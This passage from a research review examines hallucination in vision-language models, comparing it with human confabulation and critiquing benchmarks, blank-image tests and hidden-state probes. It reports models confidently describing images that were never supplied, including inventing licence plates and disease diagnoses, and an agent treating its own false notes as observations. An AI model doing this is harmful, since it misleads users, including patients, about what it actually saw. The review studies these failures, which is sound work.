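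Similar problems arise in studies of human memory. The psychologist Endel Tulving compared recall and recognition along two dimensions, one of which is the kind of cue available. *Memory GAPS* (2024) applies his design to language models, though it calls the mapping hypothetical. It notes that the conventional tests cover only two of the four possible combinations. A fairer test for VLMs would change one thing at a time, for example by asking about the clock both before and after the model writes its caption.

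### Where patients and models differ

The most basic difference is that the clinical theories concern memory, while a VLM still has the image when it answers. A model describing a picture is like Triviño and colleagues' patients when they copied a figure, which they did without inventing anything. Some patients are a closer match, such as those who deny that they are blind or misidentify objects in front of them, but the theories of strategic retrieval and temporal confusion were not about them. In a model, "retrieval" can only mean selecting the right information from what is already in the context.

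However, a model may not use the evidence available to it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied text-based agents that attempt household tasks in a simulator, write a note after each failure and reread their notes before the next attempt. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although every attempt began with the correct instruction. Across 16 such tasks, none of the 121 notes named the right object. Dixit and colleagues compare this to failed reality monitoring, because the agent treats what it wrote as something it observed. The false notes explain only part of the failures. Without them, the agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts when it had the notes, but it still failed the other 14. A newer model always named the right object but also solved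 only two tasks.

Patients also have lesions, whereas models make these errors in normal operation. To make a VLM produce errors like those of patients with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, researchers had to damage it. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA 1.6, which correctly named 158 of the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test before it was damaged. The researchers added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and left the vision encoder intact. They searched 4,000 settings and found damage that reproduced the full mix of response types for 79.5% of 278 patients. A model that misidentifies a traffic light has no comparable damage. Healthy people may be the better comparison, since they also confabulate, for instance under hypnosis or when they mistake an imagined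 event for a real one.

The third difference concerns belief. Confabulating patients believe what they say and resist correction, and some act on it, like the woman who packed her suitcase. With a model, researchers have to infer confidence from word probabilities, the model's self-reports, or whether it keeps its answer, and these measures may disagree. Researchers can't use fluency as a measure, because current models write fluently whether or not they are right.

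*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) dismisses such reservations and calls the parallel between model hallucination and human confabulation formal rather than metaphorical. It pairs the patient's belief with the model's fluency, describes patients as filling gaps, and traces their condition to hippocampal damage. All three claims are doubtful. Tests on patients have not supported gap-filling as a general explanation, and confabulating patients often have no hippocampal damage. The paper also holds that both patients and models need someone else to catch their errors, but with training, patients learned to catch some of theirs, and LLaVA denied some of its own inventions.

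### Judging the analogy by its predictions

These differences rule out treating a model as a kind of patient. A defender can reply that an analogy need not match in every respect if it predicts results nobody would otherwise have expected. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) offers the best example so far. Many theorists hold that people name a picture by first choosing a word and then assembling its sounds. A VLM also chooses a word, but it has no step that assembles sounds. If the theory is right, the pictures a damaged model struggles with should match those for which patients choose the wrong word ("dog" for a cat), but not those for which patients get the sounds wrong ("mat" for a cat).

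The researchers compared naming attempts by 88 patients with about 37 million by damaged copies of LLaVA 1.6. As expected from the analogy, the pictures that gave patients trouble also tended to give the model trouble for six of eight response types, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The analogy was also expected to fail for the two types the researchers had tied to sound, similar-sounding words and unrecognisable non-words, and their correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

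The success is more modest than "six of eight" sounds. The team had not committed to a prediction for two of the response types. Its earlier study had already found that the damaged model rarely produced similar-sounding words, so this half of the prediction was not entirely new. The correlations also leave at least three quarters of the variation between pictures unexplained. Still, the same standard suits the theories in the table above. "The language prior was stronger than the image" already explains most wrong colours, so a clinical theory has to predict something more, such as which cues will help or which errors will remain when the model is asked a yes/no question.

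### Competing uses of "confabulation"

AI researchers use the word "confabulation" in ways that partly contradict one another. *The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measures: how certain the model is of each word, how much it elaborates, and how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. The study applied them to 200 answers from a small text model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model reasoned first, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them, with 29% classed as spontaneous and 37% as provoked. Without reasoning, it refused 69% of the time. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17% with reasoning, so an accuracy score alone would have missed most of the change. But every answer was a reply to a question, so all the confabulations were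 provoked in the clinical sense. The measures describe the style of a false answer and do not show whether the model also had the true answer.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) classifies a model's wrong answer by asking the question again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, which Kim and colleagues attribute to absent or inaccessible knowledge. If a model calls a red light green until someone rephrases the question, the error is a semantic illusion in their terms but a confabulation in the sense used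 here. If the colour is decodable but no rephrasing brings it out, the error is a confabulation under both definitions.

The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations has practical value. In tests on two text models, methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and only 4% of the confabulations. On average, the rephrased questions barely changed the probability of the right answer, so they did not seem to work by giving it away. The labels depend heavily on the prompt, however. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", most of the apparent confidence disappeared, and confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrong answers.

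The test would also need a stricter threshold for images. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly even once, which is reasonable for open questions about obscure facts. But a model that guessed at random among eleven colours would have a 61% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries.

Kim and colleagues justify their choice of word by citing the clinical link between confabulation and missing memories. Evidence from patients gives this link limited support. Patients do not confabulate wherever their memory is faulty, as Dalla Barba and La Corte also point out, and HW had the knowledge he needed but did not use it.

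Kim and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for consistent errors. Yarin Gal, a co-author of their paper, also leads the Oxford group behind a well-known 2024 method for detecting confabulations, which used the word in nearly the opposite way, for arbitrary errors that change when the model answers the same question again. One of the method's developers told the University of Oxford (2024) that it would not catch consistent mistakes.

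In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend confabulation, which they define as an impulse to shape the available information into a coherent story, even when that means inventing details. They prefer the word to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, carries less stigma, and also applies to healthy people. As evidence, they report that a classifier trained to recognise stories scored hallucinated replies higher than truthful ones in three collections of dialogues. The gap was largest, 0.62 against 0.52, in a collection of replies written by people, and only 0.655 against 0.638 in the collection written by ChatGPT. The study is therefore better evidence of how people embellish than of how models do. *ReFACT* (2025) cites the paper for a looser meaning of confabulation, fluent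 and plausible text with subtle errors, and builds examples by swapping a correct term for a wrong one, such as "RNA" for "DNA".

The philosopher Sven Bernecker questions whether a confabulation has to be false. A patient who can't remember his age might still state it correctly by luck. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017), he argues that confabulation differs from memory in its causal history, because what the person seems to remember does not properly depend on an earlier representation of it. By analogy, a model that says "red" only because that is the usual answer would be confabulating even when shown a red light. The definition used here excludes such lucky answers, but they matter for any test that counts correct answers as evidence of seeing. A researcher can detect them by changing the light to green and checking whether the answer changes.

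## What grounding benchmarks show, and what models say when no image is given

Most evidence about false image descriptions comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures and questions on which researchers score a model's output without examining its hidden states. Five benchmarks appear often in the literature. Their original scores, published between 2018 and 2024, are for models that are now outdated. Their designs still matter because they determine what researchers can learn from a wrong answer, and because researchers were still using at least two of them, CHAIR and POPE, in 2026.

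### Five tests, with an item from each

CHAIR counts invented objects in captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One of their photographs shows a woman talking on a mobile phone. A captioning model added that she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one of them is not in the photograph, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. CHAIR finds objects by matching the caption's words to a list of 80 kinds, so it ignores wrong colours and anything not on the list. Chen and colleagues' figures for invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions are measures of this type.

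The scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the share of an early LLaVA model's captions that mentioned an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, so its scores are not comparable with either figure.

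Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable alternative. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are absent. The researchers choose the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what the picture does show. For a picture of a desk with a laptop but no mouse, the third method would tend to produce a question about a mouse. On questions chosen the third way, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and was right 50.8% of the time. Its F1 score, the study's main measure, was 67.0, only 0.3 points higher than a program would get by always answering "yes".

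POPE has since grown to 27,000 questions on three photo collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on about 160,000 questions of the same form before testing it on POPE. A higher score may therefore partly reflect practice with the format. The paper also reports a gain for a model trained only on other material, which is better evidence of improved grounding.

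A model that correctly answers "no" on POPE may still describe the absent object in response to other questions. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024), LLaVA-1.5 correctly denies that a picture contains a person, then describes where the person is when a question assumes there is one. If that pattern is common, a direct question may trigger a check that does not run when the object's existence is only implied.

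MMVP, introduced in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), targets the vision encoder. It uses pairs of pictures that look clearly different but that CLIP, the encoder in many open VLMs of the time, represents almost identically. Each pair had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone. A typical question is "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, but only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% level on pairs.

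LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of visual pattern as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is reasonable evidence that the encoder caused many of the errors. It doesn't prove that the encoder lost the dog's direction, because vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart and so could encode the difference. The search also compared one vector per picture, whereas a VLM receives one for every patch.

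*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead tests models with edited pictures. In one item, GPT-4V correctly answered without a map that Delaware was the farthest north of the states in question. When given a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped, it gave the same answer, which was now wrong. The researchers call this a language hallucination. When the model misreads the picture itself, edited or not, they call the error a visual illusion. By their rules, 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucinations, 46% were visual illusions and the rest were mixed or unclear. But a model that never encoded the edit would also repeat its first answer, so the language hallucination label does not establish that knowledge overrode the image.

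*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced the fifth test, MMStar, after finding that many questions in six broader benchmarks of image understanding need no picture. Examples include "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" and "What is the capital of Nebraska?" The paper suggests replacing the second with a question about the capital of the area highlighted in the image. To build MMStar, the researchers gave 22,401 existing questions to eight text-only models, dropped every question that more than two of them answered correctly, and selected 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 by hand.

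The paper also defines two measures calculated from only three scores: the VLM's accuracy with images (S_v), its accuracy without them (S_wv), and the accuracy of the language model it was built from (S_t).

$$\text{gain}=S_v-S_{wv},\qquad \text{leakage}=\max(0,\;S_{wv}-S_t)$$

On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them, a difference of 1.2 points. Its underlying language model scored 25.7%, so training on images and text raised the score without images by 17.9 points. The paper attributes this gain to test questions in the training data.

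### What a single answer leaves open

Suppose a model says that the MMVP dog is facing left when it is facing right. Failures of encoding, retrieval or monitoring could each produce this answer. In an encoding failure, the encoder produces nearly the same visual tokens for both directions. In a retrieval failure, information that there is a dog reaches the question tokens, but the direction it faces does not. In a monitoring failure, evidence for "right" reaches the answer position, but nothing stops a stronger tendency towards "left".

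More errors of the same type help decide between the explanations only if the test items vary something for which the explanations predict different results. MMVP varies how well the encoder distinguishes two pictures, and HallusionBench varies whether the picture agrees with general knowledge. Neither benchmark measures whether the missing content was decodable.

Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model can give them without using the image. A model that always says "left" is right about every left-facing dog, and one that always says "yes" is right on every POPE question about a chair that is in the image. The simplest way to detect such answers is to ask the same questions without the image.

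### Describing pictures that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions that referred to an image when none was provided. Its test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medicine, geography and handwriting. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro described a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. It also said that a newspaper was in Spanish, citing two mastheads, but at a lower thinking setting it said Chinese and quoted Chinese phrases. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 said the tissue was kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle.

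The researchers call such a reply a mirage if it describes an image that does not exist and expresses no doubt. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these models, and all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90 to 100% of the time. The consumer chat interfaces detected the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt raised their mirage rates to similar levels.

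These rates depend on an automated judge, GPT-5, which checked each reply for a mention of a missing image or a sign of uncertainty. Every reply with neither counted as a mirage, so the measure could include confident answers that describe nothing visual. The published examples leave little doubt that models often invent specific visual details, but the rate is better read as how often a model answers without mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty.

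When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases far more often than normal findings. The researchers prompted it 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including a heart tracing and a photograph of a mole, and the diseases it named included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encouraged the model to name a disease. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could write a very similar prompt.

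Gap-filling is a fair description of a model that reads out a licence plate when given no image, although it explains confabulating patients poorly, as Schnider and colleagues' questions about non-existent people and places suggested. The comparison is not exact, because "Who is Princess Lolita?" leaves more room for "I don't know" than a request to read a plate does.

### A false frame and a false detail

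Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations. A model that adds a bench to its description of a real photograph gets a detail wrong, but it is right that there is a photograph and that the user wants it described. In a mirage, the model starts from what the researchers call a false epistemic frame, a mistaken premise about what information it has, and everything it says afterwards depends on that premise.

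A mirage can contain a correct answer. If a question describes the symptoms of a common disease, the model may correctly name the disease while citing an X-ray that nobody supplied. A test that scores only the answer would count this as a success.

A mirage also fits awkwardly with the definition of confabulation used here, because without an image there is no true account of its content to decode. A researcher would instead have to ask whether the model's hidden states reflect that no image is present. Tests with blank images are relevant to this question, which belongs with the evidence on error detection.

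A user who writes "this chest X-ray" without attaching an image has already supplied the false premise, and the model may continue from it, much as LLaVA-1.5 did when a question presupposed a person. The difference between frame and detail therefore does not show that two mechanisms are at work.

### High scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos, to measure how much the scores depend on them. They published enough data to compare the two accuracies directly for three of the models and three of the benchmarks.

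| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, without → with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

The researchers divide the first accuracy by the second to get a "mirage score", which averaged 70 to 80% across the four models. This score overstates the role of text because it counts lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its mirage score from 63% to 45%.

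Asadi and colleagues also write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but the table shows the opposite for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. The model scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points. The images clearly mattered, although the models could answer many questions without them.

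The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remains. Guessing alone would cause much of this loss, since at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be right on 58% of questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The cleaned set may therefore favour questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that B-Clean can only rank the models used in the cleaning.

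Their most striking result came from training a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions of the same design, so the result is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better. But it shows that the benchmark's wording contains enough regularities for a small model to reach a top score without seeing the X-rays.

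### When the model knows that it is guessing

Benchmark designers often identify weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing. They tested one model, GPT-5.1, on the three benchmarks in the table. It was less accurate in guess mode on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in guess mode in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

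In their view, a model that responds as if an image were present can draw on associations that it does not use when it is explicitly guessing. This would resemble the retrieval failures in the clinical literature, with the odd difference that a false premise would cue retrieval better than a true one. If they are right, checks that rely on guess mode underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text alone.

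There are simpler explanations. The guess prompt also asks the model to write its reason for the chosen answer, and being told to guess may make a model less careful. Familiarity with the benchmarks is another factor. Naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both medical benchmarks, which suggests it had learned something about their questions. The researchers did not examine hidden states, and they call their explanation of the mechanism an inference.

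### Blank images in a medical examination

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from an Italian medical exam that explicitly require an image. They ran each model ten times with the real images and with a blank placeholder. With the placeholder, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell 2.4 percentage points, from 83.7% to 81.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.6 points, GPT-5-mini lost 8.5, and GPT-4o lost 27.9, falling from 83.2% to 55.3%.

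Felizzi and colleagues take the large drop as a sign that GPT-4o relies most on images. They also report that it scored so low largely because it refused to answer when the image was blank. The drop therefore depends on how willing a model is to answer without an image, as well as how much it needs one. A model that ignored images would still show a large drop if it refused to answer whenever one was blank, and good guessing from the text would keep the drop small even for a model that used every image perfectly. With only 60 questions, the differences between the other three models are too small to rank them.

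Given a blank image in place of a chest X-ray, GPT-5-mini wrote an explanation that described features in detail and correctly concluded that the marks were electrodes on the skin. In another case, Gemini 2.0 Flash invented the appearance of fluid in two brain scans and chose the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that models sometimes settle on an answer first and construct the visual evidence afterwards. That would resemble what Moscovitch calls a secondary confabulation, like HW's story about adoption. However, the order in which a model writes its reasons does not prove the order in which it reached them.

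A blank image is a mild test because nothing in it contradicts the text. Felizzi and colleagues note that an image of a different disease would be a stronger one. If the answer changed to match the new image, the model must have used it. If it didn't, either the model favored the text or it had not encoded the difference between the images.

### Probing for mirages when an image is present

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, since the text and the image may each be enough to produce the same answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe of the model's hidden states could identify, with the image present, which answers the model would also have given without it.

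The researchers labelled each reply by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. They counted a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without the image and used similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two replies' word counts. They counted it as non-mirage if the model's reply without the image was that it could not answer or needed to see the picture. They excluded cases in which the model gave a confident but different reply without the image.

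Both labels are behavioural proxies. A model might examine an X-ray properly and still get a mirage label because the text alone led to the same conclusion. The non-mirage label shows only that the model objected to a missing image, not that it used the image when it had one.

To stop a probe from relying on the topic of a question, the team had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another to a non-mirage reply about the same picture, the team used the two replies as a training pair. They then tested the probes on other replies, half mirage-like and half not, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

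They trained four types of probe on activations from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The simplest was a logistic regression on the activations of one layer for one reply. The second was a small neural network, and the third a logistic regression on all layers joined together. Neither of these did much better than the simplest type. The fourth was a logistic regression on a difference:

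$$\Delta h = h_{\text{with image}} - h_{\text{without image}}$$

The table compares two of these types with a classifier that used only the words of the reply. The probe results are for the residual stream, the main hidden state passed from layer to layer.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Single-example probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
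| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The difference probe looks far better, but it also receives activations from the run without an image, and the model's behaviour in that run helped determine the label. A case was labelled non-mirage if the model objected when given no image, and mirage if its replies with and without the image were nearly the same. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the two runs are similar, without any information about how the model used the image.

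The single-example probe is the fairer test. It clearly beats the word classifier on VQA-RAD, but by only 1.3 points for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the training set had just 18 examples. Ben-Levi and colleagues state that these probes beat the word classifier for every model, benchmark and site in the network, but their own results include an exception. On MedXpertQA, a probe on another part of Ovis scored 63.3%, compared with 66.7% for the word classifier. The evidence supports a detectable signal in some settings, and the signal is strongest for radiology questions.

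Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, textual bias and spurious images. In the first kind, the model answers from the wording without engaging with visual information. In the second, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen that content. Cleaning a benchmark's text could remove the first kind but not the second.

Their main argument is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions reveal little about the answer. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like replies there as concerning questions that people could not answer without the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. On those two benchmarks, the mix of questions that people could and could not answer without the image could make the signal less clear. The team also measured how the question's wording changed the probability that Ovis assigned to the correct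 answer. On average, the wording raised that probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on VQA-RAD.

One of their own checks counts against this account. If a mixture of two kinds were blurring the signal, training the probes only on questions that need the image should have made them more accurate, but accuracy stayed around 60%. The researchers reply that people and models may need the image for different questions, which is plausible but makes the proposal harder to refute.

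The benchmarks also differ in subject, question format and number of examples, any of which could affect a probe. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the split as a hypothesis and did not test it causally. Researchers could do so by altering the supposed false visual content in the hidden states and checking whether the answers based on it change while those that come from textual bias stay the same.

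## How often the correct content can be read from the model when its answer is wrong

Several groups have estimated how often the correct content can be decoded from a model when its answer is wrong, usually by comparing the model's answers with those of a probe or other readout for the same image. The estimates are high, but part of the gap between the readout and the model comes from advantages that only the readout has.

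### Models compared with their own vision encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks that require little knowledge beyond the picture. They joined each of four encoders to the same language model and trained only the connector, so each encoder had the same weights alone and inside the VLM.

Three of the tasks involve matching points. One picture has a marked reference point, say the tip of a cat's left ear, and a second picture has four points labelled A to D, one of which is on another cat's left ear. The VLM has to give the letter of the matching point. The readout needs no training. It picks the option whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector at the reference point. The depth task asks which of two boxed objects is nearer to the camera. For this task, Fu and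 colleagues trained a small network on another dataset to turn the encoder's features into a depth map, then compared the average depth in the two boxes.

The table gives their results for DINOv2, the encoder that learned from images alone.

| Task | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM, blank image | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Matching spots in one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
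| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Depth order | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

The readout did better than the VLM on every task with every encoder. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from 15 percentage points for object parts to 45 for spots in one scene. The largest gaps were with DINOv2, but most VLMs use encoders such as CLIP, which are trained on images paired with text. With CLIP, the gap on object parts was only about 9 points.

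With a blank image, the VLMs chose each answer letter about as often as with the real pictures. A model can score well below 25% on four-option questions if it favours letters that are seldom correct.

Fu and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the gap. The first was that visual detail is lost on its way through the model. They applied the same readouts after the connector and at successive layers of the language model, and accuracy mostly held up, apart from sharp drops in the final layer on two tasks with DINOv2. The second was that the prompt was the problem. They added up to ten trainable vectors to it and tuned them on 1,000 examples, which helped only slightly. The third was that the language model makes poor use of what it receives. They fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, changing the same number of parameters each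 time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also reduced the bias towards certain letters, which tuning the encoder did not.

They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The readouts at successive layers support this well, because they show that the features survive. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, since 5,000 examples may teach a language model a comparison it could not make before. The VLMs were also at a disadvantage because they received the pictures stitched into a single image. Models that accept several images separately did somewhat better at finding the odd object out, but the best of them, Qwen-VL, reached only 43.0%.

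These models are now old, but a much stronger one shows a similar gap. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models can count the blocks of each colour in an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, given two opposite views of it. An answer is correct only if every count is right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, and the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B was correct 3.0% of the time, but a probe on the visual input to its language model recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects.

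The researchers trained that probe on 800 generated objects. When they fine-tuned the language model on the same objects and left the encoder unchanged, the model's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.6%, slightly above the probe's. Much of the original gap may therefore have arisen because only the probe had been trained on the task. Before fine-tuning, the visual tokens contained enough information to work out the counts, but the model may have had no procedure for doing so. HW's problem was different, because he failed to use what he already knew.

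### The visual-utilization failure rate

Fu and colleagues compared average accuracies, which do not say how many individual errors occur despite good evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that number directly. They define the visual-utilization failure rate as

$$\mu=P(\phi=1\mid\text{the answer is wrong})$$

where φ is 1 if the model's representations contain enough evidence for the true answer and 0 if they do not. Nobody can observe φ, so the researchers use a probe, and their estimate is the share of wrong answers for which it finds the evidence.

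The evidence has two parts. For the red traffic light, the visual tokens must indicate where the light is, and the tokens at that location must support "red" over other colours. Each part has its own probe, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes succeed.

The researchers call their method VELens. It applies the logit lens to each visual token at each layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. The score of a token is then

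$$s=\frac{\text{competing words that rank below the target word}}{\text{all competing words}}$$

In an invented example with only four possible colours, a visual token on the lit lamp ranks "orange" 8th in the vocabulary at one layer, "red" 12th, "green" 30th and "blue" 200th. "Red" ranks above two of the other three colours, so the token scores 2/3. If "red" ranks above all three at a second token on the lamp, that token scores 1, and the average of the two gives the layer a score of 0.83. A logistic regression turns the scores from every layer into a yes or no. The researchers trained it on human annotations of which attributes each object has and lacks.

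For the object, the competing words are all other words in the vocabulary, and the probe learns to tell visual tokens inside the object's annotated box from those outside it. An attention-based probe, which measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the tokens inside and outside the box, did this better.

The best combination used the rank scores for the attribute and attention for the object, reaching an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Shape was harder to decode than colour or material, perhaps because a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden, while its shape depends on the whole outline.

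### Bounds for an imperfect probe

To allow for the probe's mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues edited the photographs in two ways that should not change the right answer. They added noise over the object, which makes the evidence weaker, or blurred everything around it, which makes the object stand out. They then prove that

$$1-\frac{N}{N_{\text{noise}}}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{D}{D_{\text{blur}}}$$

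N is the share of wrong answers for which the probe detects no evidence in the original image, and N_noise is the corresponding share for the noisy image. D is the share of wrong answers for which the probe does detect evidence in the original image, and D_blur is the corresponding share for the image with blurred surroundings.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probe finds no evidence in 20% of the errors with the original images and in 80% once noise covers the object. The evidence is truly missing in an unknown share of the errors, 1 − μ. The method assumes that the probe would find no evidence in at least 80% of those. Then 0.80 × (1 − μ) is at most 0.20, so 1 − μ is at most 0.25 and μ is at least 0.75. If blurring the surroundings raises the probe's detection rate from 0.80 to 0.90, μ is at most 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

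In the real data, the probe found the evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors (lower bound 77.5%) and 70.0% of Qwen's (lower bound 61.0%). By these estimates, most of the wrong answers would qualify as confabulations.

Two further tests support the probe. As the researchers increased the noise over the object from none to 90%, detection among LLaVA's original errors fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so the probe responds to what the picture shows. They also increased the model's attention to the object, the change that turned one answer from "wood" to "glass". This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained. Some of the 12% may be luck, since a model that switches at random to one of the ten other colours will be right a tenth of the time.

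Other studies, using different measures, also find that models can encode the correct content when they answer wrongly. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. It measured how strongly the hidden states encoded the colour shown, then divided the strength for right answers by the strength for wrong ones. Across ten models, this ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.20, so the models encoded the colour about as strongly when they were wrong as when they were right.

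*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image barely affected the answer. The models' encoders still separated altered from original images with 72 to 79% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier can detect that an image has changed without recovering the content the question is about.

### What the probe receives and the model does not

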